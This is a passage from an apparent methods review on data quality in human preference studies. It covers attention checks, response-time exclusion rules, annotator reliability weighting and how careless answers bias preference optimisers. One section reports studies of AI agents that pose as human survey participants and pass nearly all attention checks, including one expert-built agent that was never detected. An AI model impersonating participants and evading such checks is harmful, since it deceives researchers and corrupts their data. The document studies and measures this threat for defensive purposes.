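Logs are more useful when combined with other evidence. *Online46* describes a memory test for older people in which some participants wrote down the digits they were supposed to remember. The researchers flagged participants in the top tenth for both time spent outside the page and accuracy. Preference queries have no accuracy score, but a researcher could look for people who often leave the page and contradict themselves on pairs where their preference should be strong.

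Video can reveal cheating and distractions that a log of tab switches would miss. In *Effects of Proctoring on Online Intelligence Measurement*, 74 people took an online intelligence test under video supervision. Three clearly cheated, for example by photographing the screen with a phone or reading solutions aloud from one. Several times, participants left the testing area, other people were present or music was playing. However, filming people at home is intrusive and seems excessive for a ten-minute photo study.

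Mouse movements and idle time can help detect some of the distraction that other checks miss. If the mouse stays still for 40 seconds while two photos are on the screen, the participant has probably turned to something else, but the same pause is normal while someone reads two chatbot responses. A moving mouse shows that somebody is there, but not that they are looking at the options.

Scroll records are more informative for long texts, because a person who never reaches the end of a response cannot have read all of it. The instructions for Community Alignment told annotators to scroll all the way down and warned them that the page had two scrollbars. A scroll record could have shown whether they scrolled to the end, but not whether they read the text.

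### Asking participants at the end

Asking participants at the end of a study whether they were distracted takes only a few seconds and can reveal distractions that a browser log misses, such as television. In one survey that Woods and colleagues cite, 18% of MTurk workers had the television on during a study. But participants may forget a short interruption or not report it for fear of losing pay, and they usually can't say which of their 60 answers it affected.

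Careless workers may also answer carelessly when asked whether they looked up answers. In the CloudResearch study, workers who admitted looking up more answers scored lower on attention checks (correlation −0.41), but the correlation between admitting it and leaving the page was only 0.15. Some may have looked things up on a phone, and others may have said yes without reading the question. If many didn't read the question, their admissions are better evidence of careless clicking than of looking things up.

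Researchers can make honest answers more likely by promising to pay everyone regardless of their answers, as Albert and Smilek did. It would also help to ask separately whether anything interrupted the participant and whether she chose any photos without looking at them. Someone who had music on may say yes to a general question about distraction even though she made every choice carefully.

### AI systems that answer for participants

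An AI system can now pass most of the checks meant to catch inattentive people. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, tested an AI agent that completes surveys on its own. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. Its answers were also consistent with each other, so repeated questions would be unlikely to expose it.

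Participants' written reasons have also lost much of their value as a check, because AI can now write convincing ones. *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* says they were the best practice until recently, because simple bots could not write convincingly. In a study that *Increasing Rigor in Online Health Surveys Through the Reduction of Fraudulent Data* cites, people recognised AI-written texts only 40% of the time.

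Many participants may be using AI for only part of a study. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026) tracked copying and pasting on a page with an open question in a Prolific pilot study, and found that 45% of participants did one or both. Copying and pasting doesn't prove AI use, since someone might copy a question into a translation program, but the finding makes a polished answer weak evidence of careful thought.

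Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reply to Westwood* that Westwood overstated the threat, because completing one survey is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a platform that verifies its members and monitors them across studies. They also object that Westwood did not release the code, which prevents others from checking the results. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. One of the critics works for Prolific, and another used to advise the company.

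In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) measured how common AI agents might be. They tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person, and kept the five that best separated the two groups. They then gave the survey to between 76 and 205 participants from each of seven online sources.

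| Source of participants | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|
| In person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 19.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% |

The failure rate on Prolific was not significantly different from the rate among people tested in person. Some of the participants who failed were probably human, because people could also fail the tests by looking up answers or pasting text.

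Commercial AI agents working alone failed the tests every time, but one failed only 67% of the time when a person helped it. An agent that an expert built with full knowledge of the tests was never detected. It took 22.5 minutes on average, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to run for a $1 reward. It would lose money at that cost, although the cost could fall.

A study by Prolific found even lower rates. Prolific's detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but 16% of 400 responses from MTurk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* The tool had correctly classified 125 surveys by AI systems and 124 by people. Gordon, the lead author, attributes the flagged responses to old-fashioned scripted bots because their quality was so poor. Westwood objects that Prolific has a financial interest in the result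 and has not let outside researchers test the tool.

Even so, both studies found by far the highest rate on MTurk. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues also found that the platforms with low rates have sign-up procedures that make it hard to run many AI agents. For now, choosing a platform that verifies its members probably keeps out more AI agents than adding another attention check.

Undetected AI answers can change a study's results. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues asked participants how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on MTurk and 0.86 in person. After they excluded responses that failed a test, the MTurk average fell to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person average.

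The most effective of these tests analysed how participants typed, so it may be difficult to use in preference studies. A study in which people only click on photos produces no typing to analyse, though adding one open question would help.

The tests may also miss people who answer for themselves but ask a chatbot for advice. The risk is greater when annotators compare long texts than when they choose between two photos, because reading takes more effort and a chatbot can do it in seconds. A reward model trained on such answers would partly learn the chatbot's preferences instead of the annotators'.

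## Which answers should be excluded or given less weight?

Researchers can safely exclude answers given too quickly for anyone to have looked at the options. Slow answers need more care because some come from hard choices and others from interruptions, and an interruption usually makes the recorded time unreliable without affecting the choice. Excluding all of a person's answers is riskier still, since it can change the results considerably and often removes more people from some groups than from others. Giving doubtful answers less weight avoids some of these problems, as does setting the rules before anyone sees the data.

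### Time limits applied to seven answers

Suppose a person compares seven pairs of photos and takes 4, 5, 6, 7, 9, 14 and 95 seconds. Something almost certainly interrupted her during the 95-second comparison. The 14-second answer is harder to judge, since she may have glanced at her phone or found the two photos almost equally good.

| Rule | Limit for this list | Answers removed |
|---|---|---|
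| Fixed floor | 3 s | None |
| Generous fixed ceiling | 30 s | 95 s |
| Strict fixed ceiling | 10 s | 14 s and 95 s |
| Mean plus 2 standard deviations | 86.5 s | 95 s |
| Mean plus 3 standard deviations | 119.7 s | None |
| Median plus 2.5 median deviations | 14.4 s | 95 s |
| Mixture model | No limit | None outright, but the 95-second time gets almost no weight |

Fixed time limits are simple, but the researcher has to know roughly how long the task takes. A 30-second ceiling is generous for comparing two photos but far too strict for comparing two long chatbot responses.

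A limit set in standard deviations adapts to the data, but an interruption also raises the limit meant to catch it. The 95-second answer raises the mean to 20 seconds and the standard deviation to 33 seconds. In a list of seven answers, none can lie more than 2.27 standard deviations above the mean, so the 3-deviation rule would keep even an answer that took ten hours. Berger and Kiefer (2021), in *Comparison of Different Response Time Outlier Exclusion Methods*, point out that this rule needs more than ten answers to detect any outlier.

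The rule based on the person's median avoids this problem. Her median is 7 seconds, and her answers lie 3, 2, 1, 0, 2, 7 and 88 seconds away from it. The median of these distances is 2, which researchers usually multiply by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation. Adding two and a half times the result, or 7.4 seconds, to her median gives a limit of 14.4 seconds, which would be the same if she had been away for an hour. The 14-second answer is just within this limit. A smaller constant, 1.102, which suits the skewed shape of response times, lowers the limit to 12.5 seconds and excludes it.

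A mixture model has no limit. It treats the times as a mixture of ordinary and interrupted answers and estimates how likely each one is to be interrupted:

P(interrupted, given time t) = π f₁(t) / (π f₁(t) + (1 − π) f₀(t))

Here π is the share of answers that contain an interruption, and f₀ and f₁ are the distributions of response times without and with one. *The hazards of dealing with response time outliers* (Vankov, 2023) simulates response times similarly, by adding a random delay to a small share of ordinary ones.

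For the seven answers, suppose ordinary times follow a skewed (lognormal) curve with a median of 7 seconds and two-thirds of times between about 4 and 12 seconds. Suppose also that 3% of answers contain an interruption and that interruptions last 28 seconds on average, as the browser logs described earlier suggest. The 14-second answer then has a 4% chance of containing an interruption, and the 95-second answer has a chance of more than 99.9%. A 30-second answer would have a 57% chance, so its time would get a little under half the normal weight.

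The model's probabilities depend on its assumptions, especially for answers with intermediate response times. If 10% of answers contain an interruption instead of 3%, the probability that the 30-second answer contains one rises from 57% to 83%. Seven answers from one person are too few to estimate these shares, so a researcher would have to get them from other participants' answers or from browser logs.

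With any of these rules, the researcher also has to decide whether to discard the whole answer or only its response time. If the optimiser learns only from choices, there is little reason to discard an answer for being slow. If the method uses both choices and response times, the researcher can often discard the time and keep the choice. For example, ResponseRank ranks each person's comparisons by speed, and Kaufmann and colleagues show that a comparison placed in a group of its own counts as an ordinary Bradley-Terry choice. Treated this way, the 95-second answer would still show which photo the person preferred, but not how strongly.

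### How the rules perform in simulations

Berger and Kiefer compared ten exclusion rules on simulated response times, so they knew which times were genuine. Each simulated experiment had two conditions with 20 to 100 answers each, and the genuine times averaged 0.6 seconds. They replaced up to 10% of the answers in each condition with outliers, most of them slow. After applying each rule, they checked how often a standard test found a significant difference between the conditions, and compared that with how often it found one in the clean data.

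| Rule | Average share of answers removed | Change in significant results, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| No exclusion | 0% | −21 |
| Fixed floor and a ceiling 1 s above the mean | 2.2% | −9 |
| 3 standard deviations | 2.8% | −5 |
| 2 standard deviations | 5.4% | +3 |
| Fastest 5% and slowest 5% | 12.0% | +3 |
| 1.5 times the distance between the quartiles, beyond either quartile | 7.9% | +11 |
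| 2.5 median deviations, usual constant | 10.9% | +16 |
| 2.5 median deviations, smaller constant | 15.0% | +20 |

Keeping every answer hid many real differences. The median rules must have removed many genuine slow answers along with the outliers, since only about 5% of the answers were outliers on average. *Outliers May Not Be Automatically Removed* (Karch, 2024) explains how this can produce more significant results. Removing the largest values makes the data look less variable than they are, so the test overstates the significance of differences.

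The median rule therefore looks better on the list of seven than in the simulations, partly because the interruption in the list is so long that almost any rule would flag it. The simulated outliers added only about two seconds and sometimes overlapped with genuine times. Preference studies contain both obvious interruptions, such as a ten-minute absence, and short ones, such as a five-second glance at a message, that look just like time spent on a hard choice.

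Each of these rules can bias a comparison between two groups. Suppose people take longer to answer with a ranking interface than with a two-photo choice, and the researcher applies the same limit to both. The limit removes more slow answers from the ranking group, so the difference in speed looks smaller than it is. In one of Karch's simulations, with normally distributed data and a limit of 2 standard deviations, the estimated difference was 18% too small, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference only 56% of the time.

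*Outlier Exclusion Procedures Must be Blind to the Researcher's Hypothesis* (André, 2021) found that setting a separate exclusion limit for each group, instead of one common limit, can raise the false-positive rate to as much as 43%, against the intended 5%. A commentary, *The Appropriateness of Outlier Exclusion Approaches Depends on the Expected Contamination*, defends separate limits where a common limit would remove a larger share of answers from some groups than from others.

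Excluding times more than a set number of standard deviations from the mean can create a difference between groups that have the same true times. According to *Reaction Time Analysis with Outlier Exclusion* (Miller, 1991), this method makes the average of skewed times too low, by an amount that depends on the number of answers. An interface that takes more rounds could therefore look faster or slower just because each person gave more answers.

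Karch recommends keeping unusual values and using statistics that they hardly affect, such as the median. In the list above, the median is 7 seconds whether the last answer took 95 seconds or 15. He objects to removing a value only because it is extreme, but accepts removing one that is known to be wrong, such as an impossibly fast response. By the same reasoning, a browser log showing that the person left the page during the 95-second answer is a better reason to discard that time than its length is.

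### Why a ceiling is riskier than a floor

An answer given after half a second is of little use, because nobody can compare two photos properly in that time. Berger and Kiefer note that very fast responses in two-choice tasks are thought to be guesses, which should be right about half the time. A researcher can therefore use a pilot study to find the response time below which people do no better than chance on catch trials, and set that as the minimum.

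Some slow answers come from interruptions and others from near-ties, which take longer because the evidence favours neither option. The drift-diffusion model described earlier can give a rough estimate of how many near-ties a limit on response time would remove. The estimate uses the strong and weak preferences from that example, which a person with ordinary caution decides in about 5 and 10 seconds on average, and assumes that nobody is distracted.

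| Limit | Strong-preference answers removed | Weak-preference answers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Floor of 1 s | 1% | 0.3% |
| Ceiling of 20 s | 0.3% | 10% |
| Ceiling of 15 s | 1.4% | 19% |
| Ceiling of 10 s | 7% | 36% |

The floor removes hardly any answers, and would remove even fewer if the calculation included the time people need to take in the photos. A 15-second ceiling removes almost a fifth of the answers about close pairs and nearly none of the others. A dataset that started with 50% close pairs would end up with 45%, so people would seem to agree with themselves and each other more than they do.

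The distortion is larger if the optimiser also uses response times. With the 15-second ceiling, the mean response time for the weak preference falls from 9.9 seconds to 6.7, which raises the estimated preference strength from 0.20 to 0.29. For the strong preference, the estimate rises by only 4%. The optimiser would therefore overestimate how much the person cares about small differences.

A ceiling therefore has to be well above the time a hard choice takes, and it is safer to apply it only to the recorded time. In photo comparisons, a 60-second ceiling would flag the longest absences and almost no undistracted decisions, but shorter interruptions would stay in the data.

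### Excluding inconsistent people

Researchers often exclude whole participants. *Do Attention Checks Work in Removing Thoughtless Responding?* (Lundmark, Krosnick and colleagues, 2025) reports that 42% of the 139 articles published by one leading psychology journal in 2019 used attention checks to exclude people. Exclusions can remove a large share of the sample, as in the study by Ou and colleagues, which kept 360 of 635 people.

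Such exclusions can also change what an AI model learns. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people used a scale from 0 to 100 to rate how harmful requests to a chatbot were. They report that removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests and shifted the mean rating by more than 13 points.

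Their measure of inconsistency works as follows:

1. Three language models sorted the requests into 36 themes, such as self-harm or privacy. A label counted only if all three agreed on it.
2. For each person and each theme with at least five rated requests, the researchers calculated the variance of the ratings.
3. They drew random sets of the same size from everything that person had rated and calculated the average variance of those.
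4. They divided the first variance by the second.

A ratio near 1 means that a person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across random requests. Most people's average ratios were below 1, and the averages formed a continuous range, with no separate cluster of bad annotators.

The 13 points are the gap between the more consistent half of the annotators and the less consistent half, so removing the less consistent half would move the overall mean by only about half as much, or 6 to 7 points. To count the flips, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and had them vote on whether a request scored above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, the result changed for 17 requests when only the more consistent half voted, and for 11 when only the less consistent half did. The reported 18.6% may combine the two comparisons, since 17 is 18.6% of about 91 requests, while the combined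 28 is 18.6% of about 150.

The filter may have removed noise, since some of the ratings are hard to defend. One annotator scored a request for steps to override a reactor's safety controls at 100 and a nearly identical request, worded differently, at 0. Ratings of requests with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points in 17% of pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that less consistent people gave lower harm ratings, with a correlation of −0.65, and take this as evidence that the inconsistency is not simple random error. But random error could produce the same pattern. Someone who clicks at random on the scale averages about 50, so if careful people average 65, careless people will look more permissive.

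The filter may instead have removed people with different or unsettled views, because requests on the same theme are not equally harmful. Self-harm, for example, could include both a question about which household objects are dangerous for someone at risk and a request for instructions. A careful person who rates them 5 and 95 has a high variance within the theme. If she is also lenient about everything except the worst requests, she will look both inconsistent and permissive. Ghafouri and colleagues add that many people have no fixed opinion and form one when asked, depending on what the wording brings to mind. They also say that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks.

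Age, education, politics and the other traits they tested explained almost none of the differences in the ratio. The filter is therefore less likely to exclude a particular demographic group, but it could still exclude people who share a view. The study shows convincingly that the choice of annotators affects the verdicts, but not that the filtered verdicts are better. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. It would help to know how many requests' verdicts flip when half the annotators are chosen at random.

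A strict consistency rule would also flag many ordinary annotators. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a study in which annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks.

### Who fails the checks

The groups that fail attention checks more often vary by study, but younger people are frequently among them. In *Perceptions of science, science communication, and climate change attitudes in 68 countries*, 4% of those who reached the first check failed it, and 24% of those who reached the second failed that one. Younger, male and less educated people failed more often. Failure was also more common in Brazil, India and Türkiye than in Romania, Uruguay or the United Kingdom. A US survey, *Understanding, Trusting, and Applying Scientific Insights to Improve Your Health*, excluded 218 of the 923 people who finished.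 Those excluded were younger and had lower incomes than those kept, but the two groups did not differ significantly in gender or education.

In *Data Quality and Study Compliance Among College Students Across 2 Recruitment Sources*, students who identified as Black were more likely to fail a check, but failure was unrelated to age, gender or employment. Removing the 55 of 407 students who failed a check made almost no difference to how consistent the answers were within each scale. Excluding them would have made the sample less diverse for very little gain.

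Gallup found a similar trade-off in a 2023 experiment with 6,178 people from six online panels. Raynes and Marlar, in *Data Quality Issues With Opt-In Panels*, describe 20 warning signs of careless answering, such as speeding or giving the same answer to a whole block of questions. They tested four rules for removing careless respondents and compared the results under each with 24 known benchmarks. The most lenient rule removed 1% of people, and the two strictest 44% and 46%. The strict rules brought the results only slightly closer to the benchmarks. Under all four rules, the excluded people were somewhat more likely to be young, less educated, Hispanic and from the South. Raynes and Marlar recommend removing only the most flagrant cases.

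When a check excludes more people from one group than another, the effect on the results depends on how much the groups' preferences differ. Suppose half the participants are under 30, and a check removes 30% of them but only 10% of the others. The share of under-30s falls from 50% to 44%. If 70% of the younger people and 40% of the older ones prefer the brighter photo, support for it falls from 55% to 53%. A researcher can correct this by giving the remaining younger people more weight, provided that they have the same tastes as those who were removed. This correction doesn't work when the aim is to fit a design to each person, because people who fail the check don't get a design.

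Filters that flag unusual answers remove dissent more directly. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three of them on two datasets, one of ratings of harmful language and one of MTurk workers' opinions about their work. Other quality checks had already identified 15% and 19% of the annotators, respectively, as careless. But removing more than about 5% of annotators with any of the filters moved the average answers away from those of the careful annotators.

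The filters failed because they rely on careless people answering at random. Most of the careless annotators had answer patterns that looked like everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. Someone who always gives the most common answer agrees with the majority more often than a careful person with unusual opinions does. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) points out that a project can reach a high agreement score by removing the annotators who disagree. High agreement after filtering is therefore poor evidence of good data in a preference study.

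### Asking again

The researcher can repeat a query if the answer looks doubtful. In the list of seven, the optimiser could show the 95-second pair again later in the session. If the person chooses the same photo in 6 seconds, her first choice was probably sound and the 95 seconds didn't reflect how hard it was. If she hesitates again, the photos are probably close. The extra query takes her a few seconds, while a strict ceiling on response time would have discarded the answer.

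Judging a person's overall consistency takes many more repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of items, with at least 20 others in between, and say that a reliable estimate for one annotator takes 15 to 20 repeated items. An annotator who rates 2,000 items will easily reach that number. A session of 60 photo queries would include only three to five repeats, which is enough to settle a few doubtful answers but not to decide whether to exclude someone.

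When the goal is a shared verdict, a researcher can ask more people instead. *Minority Reports* (Liao, Klugmann and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many are needed for questions with a right answer. If each person is wrong 20% of the time, a majority vote of three is wrong 10% of the time. It takes seven people to get below 5% and thirteen to get below 1%. If each person is wrong 40% of the time, it takes about 65 people to get below 5%. People are wrong more often on close pairs, so settling those with extra votes is expensive.

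To save money, Liao and colleagues predict which annotators are likely to disagree with the majority and cancel those assignments in advance. In simulations with labels of street images, this cut the number of repeated answers by 35% and preserved more than 99.9% of the majority labels. The method makes sense for deciding whether an object is a pedestrian, but if it were used to collect preferences, it would leave out the views of people who are likely to disagree.

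### Weighting annotators by reliability

Weighting keeps everyone in the data but lets some people count for more. The classic method, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, estimates the right answers and the annotators' reliability together. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply it to comparisons of chatbot responses. In outline:

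1. Start with a rough guess of the true preference for each pair, for instance the majority vote.
2. Estimate how often each annotator gives each answer when the true preference is A, B or a tie. This separates someone who is often wrong from someone who just avoids committing.
3. Use these rates to recalculate how probable each true preference is, so that reliable annotators count for more.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates stop changing.

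Suppose Ana is right 90% of the time and Ben and Carl are right 60% of the time. Ana prefers response A, and the other two prefer B. If A and B were equally likely to be better beforehand, the odds in favour of A are (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4) to (0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6), or 4 to 1. The method gives an 80% probability that A is better, although B won the vote.

Huang and colleagues also make the language model learn less from contested pairs. A plain majority vote treats a 3–2 result the same as 5–0. Their formula gives more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agree, but even an evenly split pair keeps at least half the maximum weight. Models trained with the full method did better on alignment benchmarks than models trained with standard methods.

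The method assumes that each pair has one true preference, but people's tastes often differ. Suppose 70 annotators like bright photos and 30 like dark ones. The method will treat the brighter photo as the right answer and estimate that the other 30 annotators are wrong 90% of the time. This is worse than ignoring them, because a vote from someone who is nearly always wrong counts as evidence for the opposite answer, so each vote for a dark photo makes the bright one look more certain.

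*NUTMEG* (2025) addresses this problem with a model that estimates which annotators are careless while allowing for systematic differences between groups. Separating disagreement from carelessness matters in practice. In *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* (2024), an expert reviewed posts from two datasets and judged most of the minority's labels to be valid opinions.

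Reliability weights per person also need several people to judge the same pairs, or one person to judge many. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives each comparison its own weight w instead:

P(recorded choice) = w p + (1 − w)(1 − p)

Here p is the probability that the true preference matches the recorded choice. Setting w = 1 treats the choice as fully reliable, w = 0.5 treats it as uninformative, and w = 0 treats it as the opposite of the true preference. The formula also covers lapses. If there is a 20% chance that a person clicked at random, w is 0.9, because half of random clicks are right by chance.

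Giving each comparison its own weight can discount a single careless answer from a good annotator, but the data alone cannot determine that many weights. The method works only if most comparisons are reliable, and it reduces the weight of those that don't fit the rest. If a person who usually likes bright photos prefers one dark portrait, that answer could be discounted. Independent evidence, such as a failed catch trial just before the answer, would be a better reason to reduce its weight than a poor fit.

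### Fixing the rules before seeing the data

Because so many rules are defensible, a researcher can try several and keep the one that gives the result they like best, perhaps without meaning to mislead anyone. Vankov reviewed 35 papers from one journal about the Stroop colour-naming task and found 25 different ways of treating unusual response times. None of the papers justified its choice. Upper cutoffs for response times ranged from 1 to 4 seconds for the same kind of task.

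He then simulated experiments with no real difference between the conditions. Trying three rules and reporting whichever gave a significant result doubled the rate of false alarms, and trying six tripled it. Adding more participants or more answers per person did not solve the problem, because it came from choosing the rule based on its result.

The usual remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publish a dated plan before they collect the data. For a preference study, the plan should specify the minimum and maximum response times, whether exceeding the maximum excludes the choice or only its time, and how many failed checks lead to exclusion. It should also specify whether the limits are the same for every group. The numbers can come from a pilot study, as the minimum times in Ou's study did.

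An exclusion plan can still bias the results if what is being studied affects who fails the check. Suppose a tedious ranking interface makes more people fail a check at the end of the session. Excluding them leaves unusually patient people in that group, so the interface will look better than it is. *Analyze the attentive and bypass bias* recommends measuring attention before the experiment starts, with a similar task that is the same for everyone. This keeps the comparison fair, but it cannot detect people who lose interest later.

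Researchers can also plan to report the results under several rules, which can take as little as one sentence. In one study, *The illusion of moral decline* excluded 52 of 200 people for failing an attention check or contradicting themselves. It reports that including everyone would have meaningfully changed only one result, the difference between 2020 and 2016, which would no longer have been significant.

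For the list of seven answers, the mean time is 20 seconds with every answer included, 7.5 without the 95-second answer, and 6.2 without either that or the 14-second answer. The corresponding medians are 7, 6.5 and 6. Reporting all six numbers lets readers see that the full mean is high almost entirely because of one interruption, and that also excluding the 14-second answer makes little difference.

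## What do inattentive answers do to an optimiser?

Random clicks usually make an optimiser need more answers, but it still finds the right option because clicks in opposite directions cancel out. Errors don't cancel out when a participant always clicks the left photo or always picks the middle of the scale, because these habits distort the estimates in the same way every time. Interruptions also bias an optimiser that minimises task time, since they can make a design look slower than it is but never faster. Collecting more answers of the same kind won't remove these errors. Even random clicks can mislead an optimiser that has only twenty answers from one person and uses each to choose the next query.

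### What random clicks cost

A small change to the Bradley-Terry model allows for lapses. If L is the lapse rate, the probability that a person picks option A over option B is:

P(A over B) = (1 − L) / (1 + exp(−(uA − uB))) + L/2

The first term covers the answers she gives after looking at the options. The second covers her random clicks, half of which land on A. With a lapse rate of 20%, she picks the better option 68% of the time instead of 73% if her preference strength is 1, and 89% instead of 99% if it is 5. She still picks it more than half the time, so with enough answers the majority favours the better option.

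The number of extra answers depends on how much information each one carries. Statisticians measure this with the Fisher information, which for a choice between two options is:

information = (slope of P)² / (P × (1 − P))

The slope is how quickly P changes as the preference gets stronger. At a tie, P is 0.5 with or without lapses, but lapses reduce the slope from 1/4 to (1 − L)/4. This multiplies the information per answer by (1 − L)². With a lapse rate of 20%, each answer gives 64% as much information, so the optimiser needs 1/0.64, or about 1.56, times as many answers for the same precision. A session of 20 queries would grow to about 31.

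The table gives the same calculation for stronger preferences, assuming that the optimiser knows the lapse rate.

| Preference strength | Answers needed with 10% lapses | With 20% lapses | With 40% lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a tie) | 1.2 times as many | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 4.1 | 10.8 |

Lapses harm estimates of strong preferences more than estimates of weak ones. A careful person rarely chooses against a strong preference, and its strength is estimated from how rarely she does. At a preference strength of 3 and a lapse rate of 20%, almost three-quarters of the choices for the worse option are random clicks. But an optimiser that only has to find the best photo needs only a rough estimate of how bad the poor ones are.

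If the optimiser doesn't model lapses, it underestimates strong preferences. With a lapse rate of 10% and many answers, the ordinary Bradley-Terry model would estimate a true preference strength of 5 as 2.8, and a true strength of 1 as 0.89. It would still rank the better option of each pair higher.

Many experiments simulate carelessness by reversing a share of the answers. Flipping 10% of answers has the same effect as a lapse rate of 20%. For example, *Enhanced Bayesian Optimization via Preferential Modeling of Abstract Properties* (2024) flips a simulated expert's preferences with 30% probability, equivalent to random clicking on 60% of queries.

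### What one careless answer does

An optimiser searches for the utilities that make the recorded answers most probable. It does this by maximising the sum of the answers' log-likelihoods, which are the natural logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to them. An expected answer has a log-likelihood near zero, while a surprising one has a large negative value and strongly shifts the estimates towards utilities that make it more probable.

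Suppose a person prefers photo A to photo B by 5 but clicks B without looking. A model without lapses gives this click a probability of 0.67%, for a log-likelihood of about −5.0. If the model allows for a lapse rate of 10%, the probability is 5.6% and the log-likelihood is −2.9. With a gap of 10, the log-likelihoods are −10.0 without lapses and −3.0 with them. Allowing for lapses limits the penalty, which would otherwise keep growing with the gap, because there is always some chance that the click was random.

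Suppose that A is either better than B by 5 or equally good. In the model without lapses, the careless click on B is 75 times as probable if the photos are equal as it is if A is better. Each later click on A is only about twice as probable if A is better, so it takes seven of them to outweigh the one mistake. With a 10% lapse rate in the model, it takes four, and three fewer answers is a useful reduction in a session of 20 queries.

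The usual form of preferential Bayesian optimisation has no term for careless answers. As *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* describes it, the probability of a choice follows a normal curve, with a parameter for the amount of noise. This curve has thinner tails than the Bradley-Terry formula, so if both are equally steep at a tie, the careless click has a log-likelihood of about −7.1 instead of −5.0. Increasing the noise parameter would soften the penalty, but it would also make the optimiser give less weight to every careful answer.

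Theoretical results are encouraging for ordinary mistakes between similar options. *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (Kayal, Vakili and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for common types of Gaussian process, the number of choices needed to find a nearly optimal option grows at the same rate as the number of numerical scores needed. The proof assumes that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, which allows for errors on close pairs but not for random clicks on obvious ones.

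If the assumed lapse rate is too high, the optimiser will give too little weight to sincere but unexpected choices. Reliability weights can cause the same problem. The catch trials described earlier can provide a realistic estimate of the rate.

### Answers that lean one way

Always clicking left favours neither photo on average if the program places the photos at random. The clicks then act like random answers, and the lapse formula applies. They introduce bias when a photo's position depends on its content, for instance when the program always shows the current best photo on the left and a new candidate on the right.

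Suppose the new photo is always on the right, and 20% of answers are automatic clicks on the left. A new photo that is better by 0.5 should win 62% of comparisons, but here it wins only 62% of the remaining 80%, or about 50% of the total. The photos appear tied, and a thousand more answers would only strengthen the evidence for a tie. If the same share of clicks were random instead, the new photo would win 60% of the time and eventually replace the old one. People who always click right help worse photos replace better ones.

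When inattentive people choose the middle of a rating scale, they pull average ratings towards it. If 20% of ratings on a seven-point scale are automatic 4s, a photo that deserves a 6 averages 5.6 and one that deserves a 2 averages 2.4. Their order stays the same as long as the habit affects both equally. But people may choose the middle more often as they get bored, and by then the optimiser is showing better photos. If half the ratings are automatic by the end, a late photo that deserves a 6 will average 5, the same as an early photo that deserved a 5 and got careful ratings, so the optimiser would miss the improvement.

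### When the optimiser minimises time

Suppose people complete 20 tasks with the same design. Nineteen take 20 seconds, and one takes 80 because a message interrupts the person doing it. The mean is 23 seconds, 15% more than the task requires.

Modelling the logarithm of the time reduces the error. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives the geometric mean, which here is about 21.4 seconds. The logarithm also suits how these times arise. Dudley and colleagues point out that the time to find a hotel is roughly the number of hotels a person inspects multiplied by the time per inspection, and that such products tend to follow a lognormal curve, with a long tail of slow times.

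| Twenty recorded times | Mean | Geometric mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 of 20 s, one of 80 s | 23.0 s | 21.4 s | 20 s |
| 19 of 20 s, one of 620 s | 50.0 s | 23.7 s | 20 s |
| 19 of 20 s, one of 1 s | 19.1 s | 17.2 s | 20 s |

The logarithm limits the effect of a ten-minute absence but doesn't remove the bias. If one task in 20 always contains a one-minute interruption, the geometric mean for a 20-second design will stay near 21.4 seconds however many tasks people complete. This is enough to reverse a close comparison. A 19-second design interrupted at that rate has a geometric mean of 20.4 seconds, so it ranks behind an uninterrupted design that takes 20.

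Another drawback, shown in the last row of the table, is that taking logarithms makes very short times more influential. A single accidental submission after one second lowers the geometric mean far more than the ordinary mean, so a minimum time is even more important when the optimiser works with logarithms.

The median is right in all three rows, but an optimiser rarely has 20 timings for one design. It usually has one or two for each, and estimates the rest from similar designs. Dudley and colleagues' model included a noise term to account for differences between people and tasks, and they refitted it after each batch. This term makes the optimiser less certain, but it assumes that errors are as likely to be negative as positive, whereas interruptions only add time. The 90-second cut-off described earlier limits how much they can add.

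An optimiser that combines choices with response times, as in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, can mistake a choice slowed by an interruption for a weak preference.

### Why early mistakes spread

In an adaptive loop, a careless answer also affects which options people see next. As an extreme example, suppose a program searches for the best brightness by comparing a photo from the darker half of the range with one from the brighter half, dropping the losing half, and repeating this five times. If 20% of answers are random clicks and the rest are correct because the differences are obvious, 10% of the choices are wrong, since half the random clicks pick the wrong photo.

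| People asked at each step | Chance that a step goes wrong | Chance that all five steps go right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 59% |
| 3, majority vote | 2.8% | 87% |
| 5, majority vote | 0.9% | 96% |

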